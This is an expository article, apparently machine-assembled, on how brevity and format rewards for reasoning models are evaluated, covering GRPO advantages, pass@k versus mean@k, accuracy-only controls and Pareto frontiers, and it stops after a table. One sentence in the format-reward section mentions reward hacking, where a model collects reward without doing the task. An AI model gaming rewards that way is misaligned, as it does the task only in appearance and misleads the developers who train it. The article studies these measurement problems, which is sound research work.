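# Evaluating accuracy–efficiency trade-offs of auxiliary reward designs for reasoning models

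## Brevity and format rewards, and how their results are reported

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out long reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer. It generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so a longer chain takes more computation and makes the user wait longer. Much of that length can be unnecessary. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025), a small open model that was asked what 1 + 1 is wrote more than a page, covering binary, Roman numerals and the Peano axioms, before answering 2.

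Developers train reasoning models with rewards, so an obvious way to shorten their responses is to reward brevity as well. An auxiliary reward is any term added to the reward for a correct final answer. A brevity term rewards shorter responses, and a format term rewards a required layout, such as a final answer in a box.

Papers on shortening responses mostly report far fewer tokens at almost the same accuracy. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, report responses 15% to 47.3% shorter with average accuracy the same or better. *Sample More to Think Less*, whose method trains only on the shorter or more token-efficient responses, reports a saving of 46–71% "while maintaining accuracy". That percentage refers to the extra length that ordinary training had added, so the cut in total length is smaller. How far a reader can trust such results depends on how the researchers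 measured both length and accuracy.

### The rewards

Reinforcement learning scores a model's attempts at a task and trains the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics, a simple program can score an attempt by comparing its final answer with the known one. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, has the model write several responses to the same question and compares their rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) sampled 16 responses per question. A response's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

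Let y be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let L be the length of the response in tokens. Three rewards cover most of what follows:

- Correctness alone: r = y
- Linear length penalty: r = y − L/Lmax, where Lmax is the greatest length that training allows
- Cut-off: r = 1 if y = 1 and L is at most a target length; otherwise r = 0

Suppose a model writes four responses to one question, with Lmax at 16,000 tokens and the target at 4,000. The table gives each response's reward, with its advantage in brackets.

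| Response | Correctness alone | Linear penalty | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 4,000 tokens | 1 (+1.00) | 0.75 (+1.34) | 1 (+1.73) |
| Correct, 12,000 tokens | 1 (+1.00) | 0.25 (+0.45) | 0 (−0.58) |
| Wrong, 4,000 tokens | 0 (−1.00) | −0.25 (−0.45) | 0 (−0.58) |
| Wrong, 12,000 tokens | 0 (−1.00) | −0.75 (−1.34) | 0 (−0.58) |

Under the cut-off, the long correct response earns the same reward as a wrong one, so the model gets no credit for solving a question that needs 12,000 tokens. The linear penalty still ranks the two correct responses highest here, but it also rewards a short wrong answer more than a long wrong one. If all four responses were wrong, their rewards would differ only by length, and training would favour the shortest.

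These pressures appear in experiments. Wu and colleagues used the cut-off with a 4,000-token target and split their training questions by whether the model solved them in more than half of eight attempts. When they trained on the harder group alone, response length collapsed and accuracy on competition problems fell sharply. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, applied the linear penalty to Qwen3-4B, another small open model. Responses at first became shorter while correctness held, but the mean length later rose again, mostly because wrong responses got longer.

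Arora and Zanette designed a gentler penalty. Their reward is y × (1 − α × f), where f rises from 0 to 1 as a response gets longer relative to the correct responses to the same question, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the penalty's strength. With α = 0.2, a correct response of average length earns 0.9, a correct response of any length earns at least 0.8, and a wrong one earns nothing. However, a small α does not guarantee mild pressure toward brevity if the rewards are divided by their standard deviation. When every response in a group is correct, the rewards differ only by length, and the division scales those differences to the same size whatever α is. Arora and Zanette therefore left the division out. When they put it back as a test, length fell quickly and accuracy dropped sharply with it.

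A format term rewards a response for following layout rules. DeepSeek-AI rewarded the model for enclosing its reasoning in thinking tags, and weighted this reward equally with the one for accuracy. Other researchers give it less weight. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025), a correct answer earns 1.0 and good formatting earns 0.1, each regardless of the other. It is unclear whether the format term is needed. A survey by Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, cites evidence that models learn the layout quickly from a good prompt and the correctness reward alone. It also warns that format terms can invite reward hacking, where a model collects the reward without doing the task. Layout also affects measured accuracy, because the checking program has to find the answer before it can mark it.

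### The usual tests

Most of these papers use the same few benchmarks, which are mostly math problems with short answers that a program can check. As a rough guide to difficulty, the last column gives the accuracy that *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

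| Test | Questions | Material | Accuracy of the 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | Grade-school word problems | – |
| MATH-500 | 500 | Competition problems in seven subjects | 84.9% |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | US high-school contest | 71.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | Olympiad mathematics | 52.4% |
| Minerva | 272 | Undergraduate science and mathematics | 30.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | Invitational contest for strong school students | 28.7% |
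| AIME 2025 | 30 | The same contest a year later | 22.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | Graduate-level multiple-choice science | – |
| LiveCodeBench | 511 (release v2) | Programming-contest problems | – |

The same benchmark name can refer to different sets of problems. *Beyond Model Scaling* (2026) describes a version of GPQA with 448 questions, while *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) uses only the 198-question Diamond subset. OlympiadBench has 8,476 problems across several sciences, some with images, and *When2Think* (2026) uses 674 of them, all text-only mathematics problems in English. The 40 AMC questions in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) come from two contests, the 2023 AMC 12A and 12B. LiveCodeBench keeps adding problems, so its size depends on the release; the figure of 511 is from *Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2025).

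The number of questions in a benchmark matters when reading its scores, because one AIME question is worth 3.3 percentage points and one GSM8K question is worth less than a tenth of a point.

### Counting successes: mean@k and pass@k

A model picks its tokens partly at random, so it may solve a question on one try and miss it on the next. Researchers therefore draw several responses per question and commonly score them in one of two ways. Mean@k is the average accuracy over k responses per question, which estimates pass@1, the chance that a single response is correct. Pass@k is the share of questions for which at least one of k responses is correct.

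Suppose two models each give four responses to each of two test questions. Model A gets two responses right on each question, while model B gets all four right on the first and none on the second. Both have a mean@4 of 50%, but A has a pass@4 of 100% and B has a pass@4 of 50%. If brevity training turned A into B, a table of mean@4 would show no change, although the model could no longer solve the second question in four tries.

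Wu and colleagues shortened the responses of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct on AIME 2025 from 6,900 to 5,100 tokens. Mean@8 stayed at 60.83%, while pass@8 fell from 83.33% to 76.67%. With 30 questions, that is a drop from 25 solved to 23, which is too small to support much of a conclusion, but reporting only mean@8 would have hidden it.

When researchers have drawn more than k responses, they can estimate pass@k from all of them. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard formula. With n responses to a question, of which c are correct,

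pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k responses picked from the n are all wrong. With four responses and one correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%. The tempting shortcut is to take the observed success rate of 25% and compute 1 − 0.75², which gives about 44%. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut consistently underestimates pass@k.

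Labels need checking here as well. Arora and Zanette report an "average pass rate@k", which sounds like pass@k and is in fact mean@k.

### A results table, read closely

Arora and Zanette's experiments date from early 2025 and use models that are long out of date, but they present their results in what is still the usual way. They compare the starting model, before training with the auxiliary reward, with the shortened versions, and give accuracy and mean tokens for each. They trained their main model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for 100 steps on 3,200 mathematics problems at several values of α, and averaged three training runs for each value. They capped test responses at 32,000 tokens, which matters because a truncated response usually has no answer to mark. They drew one response per question on GSM8K, three on MATH-500 and ten on AIME 2024, and added two tests outside mathematics.

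| Test | Starting model | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.0%, 1,547 tokens | 90.3%, 528 | 87.2%, 263 |
| MATH-500 | 93.2%, 4,086 tokens | 91.0%, 2,568 | 89.1%, 2,121 |
| AIME 2024 | 56.3%, 12,837 tokens | 53.0%, 10,802 | 52.3%, 9,410 |
| CommonSenseQA | 67.0%, 727 tokens | 66.2%, 524 | 66.4%, 464 |
| Logical Deduction | 82.6%, 3,905 tokens | 80.6%, 2,485 | 80.3%, 2,023 |

The paper's introduction reports that this model uses 50% fewer tokens overall with less than 5% reduction in accuracy, and 16% fewer tokens on AIME 2024 with a drop of 3.3 points. Both results are consistent with the table, but they describe models with different values of α, and no single model in the table both halves the tokens overall and loses only 3.3 points on AIME. The AIME figures are for α = 0.1, which uses only 37% fewer tokens averaged over the five tests, with a relative accuracy loss of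 2.7%. The overall figure fits α = 0.2, which uses 48% fewer tokens with a 4.1% loss on average, and 27% fewer tokens with a 4.0-point loss on AIME 2024.

The units also differ. "Less than 5%" is a loss relative to the starting accuracy, while the AIME drop is in percentage points. The α = 0.2 model loses 7.1% of its starting accuracy on AIME 2024, well above the average. The loss on GSM8K looks even worse when measured by wrong answers, which rise by 60%, from 8.0% to 12.8%, as accuracy falls from 92.0% to 87.2%. GSM8K tests grade-school arithmetic and has the largest token saving, 83%.

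In an earlier version of the paper, from February 2025, Arora and Zanette reported the same 16% saving on AIME 2024 "while slightly increasing accuracy"; the May version reported the 3.3-point drop instead. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so one lucky training run could produce a gain like the one first reported.

Arora and Zanette print every number needed to work this out, and they list a small loss of performance among the method's limitations. A summary that gives only "half the tokens for under 5%" leaves out the AIME and GSM8K results, which creates a hidden accuracy loss, meaning a real fall in accuracy that the headline figures do not show. The full numbers may be in an appendix, as they are here, or the researchers may never have run the test that would reveal the fall. Any headline figure depends on the comparison model, which of their trained models the researchers show, the token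 limit per response, whether they merge accuracy and length into one score, whether they separate easy questions from hard ones, the choice of tests, how their program reads the answers, and the number of responses sampled.

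## The comparison model: starting point or accuracy-only training

Arora and Zanette measured their accuracy loss of less than 5% against the starting model. But the shortened model had both a brevity term in its reward and more training, and more training can raise accuracy by itself. When AReaL, an open-source reinforcement learning project, trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B in three stages, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 28.8% to 33.2%, then 34.2%, then 40.2%. Responses even got shorter during the first stage. A brevity term could cancel much of a gain like this and still leave the model more accurate than it was at the start.

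To separate the two changes, researchers can train a second model on the same data for the same number of steps with the correctness reward alone. This is an accuracy-only control. Let S be the accuracy of the starting model, C that of the control, and B that of the model trained with the brevity term. Then

B − S = (C − S) − (C − B).

The first bracket is the accuracy gained from training, and the second is the accuracy lost by adding the auxiliary term. A paper that reports only B and S gives only the difference between the two. If B equals S, the gain and the loss could both be zero or both be ten points.

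### Up 5.7 points or down 1.5

*How Far Are We from Optimal Reasoning Efficiency?* (Gao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports enough to compare its method with both the starting model and accuracy-only training. The study used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen3 at 4 and 8 billion, with 135,000 mathematics problems for training. The tests were AMC 2023, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and Minerva, with 32 responses per question and a limit of 32,000 tokens per response. The paper's method, REO-RL, stops each training response at several lengths, makes the model answer immediately from its partial reasoning, and rewards each correct answer. Reaching the correct answer earlier earns more of these rewards, so responses get shorter without an explicit length penalty.

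Averaged over the four tests, the distilled 7B model scores 57.2% with 9,764 tokens. The model trained only for accuracy, which Gao and colleagues label "Vanilla RL", scores 64.4% with 11,283 tokens, and REO-RL scores 62.9% with 5,966. REO-RL is therefore 5.7 points better than the distilled model, which in the formula is a 7.2-point gain from accuracy-only training and a 1.5-point loss from the length method.

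The choice of comparison also changes the token saving, but in the opposite direction from the accuracy gain. REO-RL uses 39% fewer tokens than the distilled model and 47% fewer than the accuracy-only model, because accuracy-only training made responses longer. A careless summary could combine the 5.7-point accuracy gain over the distilled model with the 47% token saving over the accuracy-only model, although neither comparison produced both results.

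The result is different for the smaller, 1.5B model. The distilled version averages 39.1% accuracy, accuracy-only training 46.9% and REO-RL 48.8%, so REO-RL scores 1.9 points higher than accuracy-only training.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split between model sizes in code generation. Its method, GR³, multiplies the correctness reward by a factor that shrinks as a response gets longer relative to the others in its group. On LiveCodeBench, the 7B model trained with GR³ scores 3.9 points higher than its starting model but 0.8 points lower than the accuracy-only control. The 1.5B model scores higher than both its starting model and its accuracy-only control.

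| Experiment | Before training | Accuracy-only | With length method | Change from before | Change from accuracy-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 7B, mathematics | 57.2% | 64.4% | 62.9% | +5.7 | −1.5 |
| Gao and colleagues, 1.5B, mathematics | 39.1% | 46.9% | 48.8% | +9.7 | +1.9 |
| Li and colleagues, 7B, code | 37.7% | 42.4% | 41.6% | +3.9 | −0.8 |
| Li and colleagues, 1.5B, code | 17.7% | 23.4% | 24.9% | +7.2 | +1.5 |

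Gao and colleagues have no accuracy-only row for the Qwen3 models, so they measure changes in those models from the starting model. The arrows in their main results table therefore show changes from different baselines in different blocks, and a one-point drop for Qwen3-8B is not equivalent to a one-point drop for the distilled 7B model. The missing control may matter less for Qwen3, since Gao and colleagues found that these models were already about as accurate as the best versions they could train from them. This suggests that accuracy-only training would improve them little, and so that the error in the measured accuracy loss is small.

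### Is the control really a control?

The "Vanilla RL" rows probably do not meet the definition above. To save time, Gao and colleagues started length training from two public models that had already been through reinforcement learning, AReaL-Boba-RL-1.5B and Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, rather than from the distilled models. They never say outright whether "Vanilla RL" is one of these checkpoints as downloaded or a version that they trained further. In the conference abstract of *How Far Are We from Optimal Reasoning Efficiency?* they describe it as "vanilla RL with outcome reward", which fits either reading. However, they explain how they trained the rival methods and give no training recipe for this row, so the downloaded checkpoint seems more likely.

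If so, the accuracy-only model is the starting model for length training, and REO-RL adds further training on top of it. An equal-compute control would continue training Skywork-OR1-Math-7B on the same problems with only the correctness reward, using as much compute as REO-RL used. If that raised accuracy from 64.4% to 66%, the accuracy loss from REO-RL would be 3.1 points rather than 1.5. The 1.5B model's 1.9-point advantage could also come from the additional training.

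Comparing a model with its starting point could also overstate how much a method lowers accuracy. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, warn that training proprietary models on small academic datasets often lowers their accuracy, even before a length penalty lowers it further. If continued accuracy-only training took the 7B model down to 63%, REO-RL itself would have lowered accuracy very little. In Liu and colleagues' own experiments, training on a small dataset cut response length by 55% but lowered accuracy on some tasks, which they attribute to insufficient data. Only a control trained on the same dataset without the penalty could separate the effects of the data and the penalty.

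Equal training can mean equal steps or equal computation. Li and colleagues compare several methods at step 800, which is a clean design, although each step takes more computation when the model writes longer responses. On AIME 2024, their accuracy-only model scores 41.0% with 12,885 tokens, and a model trained with a 4,000-token cut-off scores 32.5% with 3,419. These appear to be 1.5B models, judging by their scores. AReaL reports 28.8% for the distilled 1.5B model on the same test. A paper that compared the cut-off model only with its starting point could therefore have reported a gain of several points, even though the accuracy-only model scores 8.5 points higher. On MATH-500, the accuracy-only and cut-off models differ by only 0.7 points.

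### Brevity pressure inside the control

Even a control that uses only the correctness reward can put pressure on response length. In *DLER* and many similar experiments, developers limit how many tokens the model may write during training. A response that hits the limit usually earns nothing, as it would under the cut-off reward.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection*, tested the effect of this limit alone. They took DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which its developers had trained with limits of up to 24,000 tokens, and continued training it with ordinary GRPO, a correctness reward and a limit of 4,000 tokens. To see how severe that limit was, they shortened a set of 8,000-token responses to 4,000 tokens and graded them again. About 29% of the responses that had been correct now failed. Most of these failed because they had lost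 just the boxed answer or the last few steps.

The resulting model is compared with two methods designed to shorten responses. ThinkPrune tightens the token limit in stages, and LAPO learns suitable lengths from successful solutions. The averages cover five mathematics tests.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.4% | 5,118 |
| Correctness reward, 4,000-token limit | 53.6% | 3,775 |
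| ThinkPrune | 53.4% | 4,004 |
| LAPO | 53.3% | 4,127 |

ThinkPrune and LAPO both look successful compared with the starting model, with about a point more accuracy and roughly a fifth fewer tokens. But they are slightly less accurate than the plain run and use more tokens. These tests show no sign that their more elaborate designs added anything to a short training limit.

The plain run, however, lost 0.9 points on three tests outside mathematics, where ThinkPrune and LAPO lost nothing. Its accuracy in mathematics also became unstable and declined later in training, so the result depends on when Wang and colleagues stopped. They chose checkpoints using AIME 2024, which is also one of the five tests.

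A control with the same short limit measures what an explicit length term adds. Measuring the effect of all the pressure toward brevity also requires a control with a long limit. More generally, a method that changes several things needs a control for each. For instance, *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) combines length penalties with rewards for individual reasoning steps, so it includes a version with the step rewards and no length penalties, as well as standard GRPO. The full method matches or beats that version's accuracy with far fewer tokens, which is better evidence for the penalties than an improvement over GRPO would be.

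Even with a suitable control, most of an average accuracy gain can come from one small test. *Balancing the Reasoning Load* (2026) reports average accuracy of 65.49% with 6,324 tokens for GRPO alone, and 66.79% with 5,494 tokens when its length method is added. About 70% of that 1.3-point gain comes from the 30 questions of AIME 2024, one of six tests.

### Rival methods: copied scores and new runs

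Papers also compare their method with other groups' methods, using scores from three kinds of source. The easiest to use is the competing method's own paper. *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (2026) puts scores copied from earlier papers in the same table as its own results and clearly labels which are which. It also notes that one competing method, AdaptThink, had a far larger training budget, and cautions against treating the comparison as like-for-like.

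Scores copied from other papers reflect differences in test set-up, which can be larger than the effect under study. The unmodified DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scores 52.4% on AIME 2024 according to Li and colleagues, 55.0% according to AReaL, 55.3% according to Gao and colleagues, and 56.3% in Arora and Zanette's table. These scores span 3.9 points, while the measured accuracy loss from REO-RL is 1.5 points.

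Researchers can remove this problem by downloading the rivals' trained models and testing them all the same way. Li and colleagues did this for four 7B models. GR³ scores 60.1% on AIME 2024 and the rivals score between 47.9% and 51.7%, a lead of at least 8.4 points. But their own accuracy-only model scores 57.1%, at least 5.4 points above every rival. Most of the lead therefore comes from their training run rather than from how GR³ handles length. The fairer comparison is with their accuracy-only model, which GR³ beats by 3.0 points with 28% fewer tokens.

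Retraining every competing method takes the most compute of the options. Gao and colleagues did so in one codebase, which removes most differences in data, starting model and testing. However, it also makes the results depend on how well someone else implements and tunes each method. For example, Gao and colleagues found that L1, which trains a model to keep to a stated token budget, worked mainly for budgets below 4,000 tokens. When they extended its training to 24,000 tokens, the 1.5B model wrote about 20,000 tokens per AMC question whether they asked for 2,048 or 8,192.

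Li and colleagues also got a poor result with Arora and Zanette's penalty. With α = 0.2, accuracy on MATH-500 was only 60.5%, against 87.2% for the accuracy-only model. Arora and Zanette trained without dividing by the standard deviation, but the version of GRPO that Li and colleagues describe includes that step. If they kept it when testing the penalty, the score is weak evidence about the method as Arora and Zanette used it. A new run can also understate a method's accuracy because the grading program fails to read its answers. Researchers can check a new run by seeing whether it comes close to the method's published result on its original model.

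### The case for the starting model

A good reason to compare with the starting model is that a user would otherwise deploy it. Someone who runs Qwen3-8B benefits from replacing it with a version that is equally accurate and costs half as much to run, even if a different training run would have produced a more accurate model.

Controls also cost money. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists reinforcement learning runs that took from hundreds to tens of thousands of GPU-hours and cost $100 to $100,000. Gao and colleagues needed up to 4,000 GPU-hours per experiment. A group that can afford only one such run cannot also run a full control.

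Neither argument always holds. The user of a distilled 7B model could have downloaded Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, so the accuracy-only model was also a realistic alternative. Training a small model can also take only modest compute. Wang and colleagues' 500-step GRPO run would take about 39 hours on eight GPUs at the speed they report.

Papers also sometimes claim too much from a comparison with the starting model, which measures the total effect of training rather than the method's contribution. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained five models on a 40,000-problem mathematics dataset, and their main table compares each with its starting point. One version of their method raises Qwen-8B's accuracy from 61.9% to 68.3% while cutting tokens from 6,252 to 2,313. That may be enough for someone who only wants to use the model, but the table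 has no accuracy-only row, so it can't show how much of the 6.4-point gain would have come from training on the same problems for accuracy alone.

DeepScaleR-1.5B's developers had already trained it with reinforcement learning on the same dataset, so it probably had less to gain from further training. In Zeng and colleagues' table, its accuracy falls from 59.6% to 56.1% with one version of the method and to 55.9% with the other.

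## Pareto frontiers of accuracy against tokens

In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, DeepScaleR-1.5B lost about 3.5 points of accuracy, while its responses shrank from 4,741 tokens to 1,698 with one version of the method and 1,993 with the other. Whether that trade-off is good depends on how accurate other models are at a similar length. Researchers usually compare them by plotting accuracy against mean tokens. Each trained model, tested under stated settings, is one point on the plot, called its operating point.

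One operating point dominates another if it is at least as accurate, uses no more tokens, and is better on at least one of the two. The 1,698-token version of DeepScaleR-1.5B dominates the 1,993-token version because it uses fewer tokens and is slightly more accurate. The Pareto frontier is the set of points that no other point dominates.

When models are sorted from fewest tokens to most, the frontier consists of those more accurate than every model before them. Here are five invented models, with E as the starting model.

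| Model | Mean tokens | Accuracy | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 48% | Yes |
| B | 4,000 | 55% | Yes |
| C | 5,000 | 53% | No, B dominates it |
| D | 8,000 | 60% | Yes |
| E | 11,000 | 60% | No, D dominates it |

D is a better choice than E because it is just as accurate and uses fewer tokens. The frontier doesn't determine whether B is better than D, since B uses half as many tokens but is five points less accurate.

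A model on the frontier can also be worse than a random mix of two other models. Suppose a new model, F, scores 56% with 6,000 tokens. None of the five existing models dominates it, so it joins the frontier. But sending each question at random to B or D, with equal chances, would average 57.5% with the same 6,000 tokens.

### Why one point is not enough

Suppose an established length penalty gives 58% accuracy with 6,000 tokens and a new one gives 55% with 4,000. Neither dominates. The new penalty might be better designed, or it might just be stronger, in which case a heavier weight on the old penalty would have produced the same result. Researchers can find out by training several models that differ only in the old penalty's weight. The new penalty is worse if the old one reaches 57% at 4,000 tokens, but better, at least at that length, if the old one reaches only 52%.

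A method's accuracy and token use can depend heavily on its reward weights. One version of Zeng and colleagues' method gives a bonus to tokens the model was confident about and penalises the others once a response runs long. On Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, one pair of weights gave 36.1% accuracy with 2,291 tokens. A heavier penalty gave 36.3% with 1,806, and raising the bonus as well gave 39.9% with 2,179. Both later settings dominate the first, so a comparison using only the first would underrate the method's accuracy by 3.8 percentage points.

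Some models have a reasoning-effort setting that provides a ready-made sweep. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b at low, medium and high effort. It scored 43.3%, 56.6% and 80.0% on AIME 2025, and 89.6%, 95.6% and 95.4% on MATH-500, where high effort gave no improvement over medium. Comparing a shortened model only with gpt-oss-20b at high effort would therefore make the token savings on MATH-500 look far more impressive than they were.

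A sweep can also explain why shortened models sometimes gain accuracy. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares several length-control methods in one controlled setup and finds that accuracy peaks at an intermediate length in both mathematics and code. If the starting model's responses are longer than that, almost any mild pressure toward brevity will make them shorter and more accurate, so the gain is weak evidence for the particular penalty. However, the accuracy of the model's most common answer kept improving with length even where single-response accuracy levelled off or fell. Someone who takes a majority vote over many responses could therefore lose accuracy by shortening them, even if the usual plot shows no loss.

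### Four penalties under one recipe

In *DLER* ("Doing Length Penalty Right"), Liu and colleagues tested whether the design of the length penalty matters much. They started with the plain cut-off, which earlier researchers had often found to hurt accuracy. Liu and colleagues suspected that the training algorithm, rather than the penalty, caused this loss, so they made three changes to the algorithm.

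The first was how rewards are converted into advantages. A tight cut-off gives many correct responses a reward of zero, which makes the rewards noisy, and dividing by each group's standard deviation distorts the advantages. Liu and colleagues still subtracted the group's mean but divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch. On AIME 2024, accuracy under ordinary GRPO kept falling during training, while accuracy under their version began to recover after about 100 steps and ended around 3% higher at a similar length.

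GRPO also limits how far one update can change the probability of a token, and tokens beyond the limit drop out of the update. Many of the tokens that hit the upper limit were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which the model uses to start a new line of reasoning. Liu and colleagues raised the upper limit so that the model kept exploring.

Last, Liu and colleagues replaced questions whose 16 responses all earned the same reward, because the model learns nothing from them about how to solve them. At the start of training, nearly half the questions earned 16 zeros, mostly because every response ran past the cut-off. Later, about 40% earned 16 ones. Without these replacements, the model's responses settled at about 2,000 tokens, although the cut-off allowed 4,000.

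After DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was trained this way on 40,000 competition problems, its average response length across five mathematics tests fell from 7,747 tokens to 2,405. Accuracy rose on every test, by 0.2 points on AIME 2024 and 4.1 on Minerva, though there was no control trained with an accuracy-only reward.

Liu and colleagues then kept the recipe and compared the cut-off with three other reward designs: a cosine penalty based on distance from the target length, L1's maximum-budget penalty, and Laser, which gives a bonus for staying within a target length. On MATH, AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench, every model on the frontier was trained with the new recipe. Laser with the new recipe was more accurate than the Laser models its developers had released, at a similar or shorter length. Changing the penalty moved a model along the frontier but not beyond it, and the plain cut-off matched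 or beat the more complex designs. The cut-off also needed the least compute to train with, because generation stops there.

The evidence supports the recipe better than the claim that the penalties share one frontier. Any set of points in which none dominates another forms a frontier by definition, so four models that trade accuracy for length will always appear to lie on one. Showing that the penalties share a curve would require varying the cut-off and finding that the resulting curve passes through the points of the other three penalties. As Liu and colleagues describe the comparison, every penalty had the same target of 4,000 tokens. They also tested only one 7B model, on mathematics alone.

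Even so, the result is a problem for papers that credit a new penalty with a better trade-off. Such papers often compare their model with other groups' released models, so, as with GR³, much of the lead may come from the training run rather than the penalty. The effect can be large: Liu and colleagues' 7B model beats a released Laser model on all five tests with 25% fewer tokens, even though its penalty is simpler. If they had used a new, elaborate penalty, it would probably have been credited with the gain. A fair test of a new penalty is to train a second model with the plain cut-off and everything else unchanged.

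*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) keeps the plain cut-off and varies only the training objective, so any gain must come from the objective. Wang and colleagues found that a short training limit alone could match two dedicated methods, and they think it is unclear how much of the shortening comes from length rewards. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* compares ways of distributing a penalty over the steps of a response. Spreading it evenly gave 53.4% accuracy with 4,676 tokens, while concentrating it on unimportant steps gave the same accuracy with 3,486, a quarter fewer. This is evidence that design can matter, although a heavier even penalty might also have reached 3,486 tokens without losing accuracy.

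### Matched tokens and matched accuracy

When two methods differ in both accuracy and response length, a fair comparison holds either accuracy or length fixed. Researchers check which method is more accurate at the same token count, or which uses fewer tokens to reach the same accuracy.

Zeng and colleagues make both comparisons with Qwen3-0.6B. The version of their method that did best on this model, "anchoring", puts pressure only on low-confidence tokens in overlong responses.

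 The table lists it with the other methods they ran on the same model, averaged over four mathematics tests.

| Method | Mean tokens | Accuracy | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoThink (skips the reasoning) | 1,156 | 10.3% | Yes |
| Zeng and colleagues, confidence bonus | 1,806 | 36.3% | Yes |
| DEER (stops once a trial answer looks confident) | 1,891 | 16.0% | No |
| Zeng and colleagues, anchoring | 2,023 | 42.3% | Yes |
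| PEAR (rewards based on the model's uncertainty) | 4,240 | 41.8% | No |
| GRPO, correctness reward | 4,461 | 42.3% | No |
| ETR (rewards falling uncertainty) | 4,566 | 42.2% | No |
| L1 (keeps to a token budget) | 4,573 | 43.2% | Yes |
| O1-Pruner (penalises length against a reference) | 5,248 | 39.5% | No |
| Starting model | 5,890 | 40.7% | No |

Anchoring matches GRPO's accuracy with 55% fewer tokens and ETR's with 56% fewer. L1 is 0.9 points more accurate than anchoring and stays on the frontier, but that lead is only slightly larger than the 0.8 points that a single AIME question adds to the average.

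Anchoring beats DEER by 26 points at about 2,000 tokens, but this matched-token result is weaker than it looks. DEER got half of MATH-500 right but scored 0.0% on both AMC and OlympiadBench, which have 758 questions in total. The untrained starting model scores 39.8% on AMC and 36.6% on OlympiadBench, so DEER's zeros look more like a failure in generating or grading the answers than a measure of the method.

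The token count at which researchers compare models can also change which one wins. Zeng and colleagues report that their 8B model beats Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of Google's flagship models at the time, by 62.7% to 54.4% at about 1,500 tokens. For that comparison, they told Gemini to think for at most 2,048 tokens. When they raised the limit to 8,000 in an appendix, Gemini scored 88.0% with an average of only 2,581 tokens. That is about 20 points higher than their most accurate 8B model, which scores 68.3% with 2,313 tokens. Zeng and colleagues report both results and say that they don't claim parity, but the abstract mentions only the win.

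The same difference between methods can look large or small depending on whether they are compared at matched tokens or matched accuracy. Suppose an old method reaches 59% at 6,000 tokens and 60% at 10,000, and a new one reaches 60% at 6,000. The new method is one point more accurate at matched tokens, or uses 40% fewer tokens at matched accuracy. The flatter the old method's curve, the larger the token saving looks relative to the accuracy gain.

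### How frontier plots mislead

Many plots show a curve for the paper's own method but a single point for each baseline. In *ADaPT*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models whose first token determines whether they reason at length or answer quickly. Users can shift that choice at test time, so one trained model yields a curve. Three baselines appear as single points, including Arora and Zanette's method, which could also be plotted as a curve by varying its weight.

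The plot is fairer than it sounds. ADaPT has a real advantage in producing a curve without retraining, since each new point for Arora and Zanette's method takes another training run. With Qwen2.5-7B, ADaPT at its default setting dominates all three rivals on the average of seven tests, scoring 62.7% with 1,031 tokens. On OlympiadBench, Arora and Zanette's method is more accurate than ADaPT's default, at 36.5% with 2,782 tokens against 35.8% with 1,996. But ADaPT scores 40.2% with 3,071 tokens when forced to always reason at length, and randomly mixing that setting with the default would give about 39% at 2,782 tokens. The plot can't show where the rivals' own curves would run.

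Flipping a coin to choose between ADaPT's two modes would average about 61.0% accuracy at 1,031 tokens, so the model's own choices add 1.7 points. On OlympiadBench, a coin flip would give 36.2%, slightly more than ADaPT's 35.8%, so the model seems no better than chance there at telling which questions need long reasoning.

In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve three problems in one response under a shared token limit. Their frontier plot tracks their own models over the course of training, using results from a single test, Minerva, where their 1.5B model had its largest gain.

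| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 40.0%, 8,482 tokens | 33.3%, 3,173 |
| AMC 2023 | 85.0%, 5,713 tokens | 87.5%, 2,637 |
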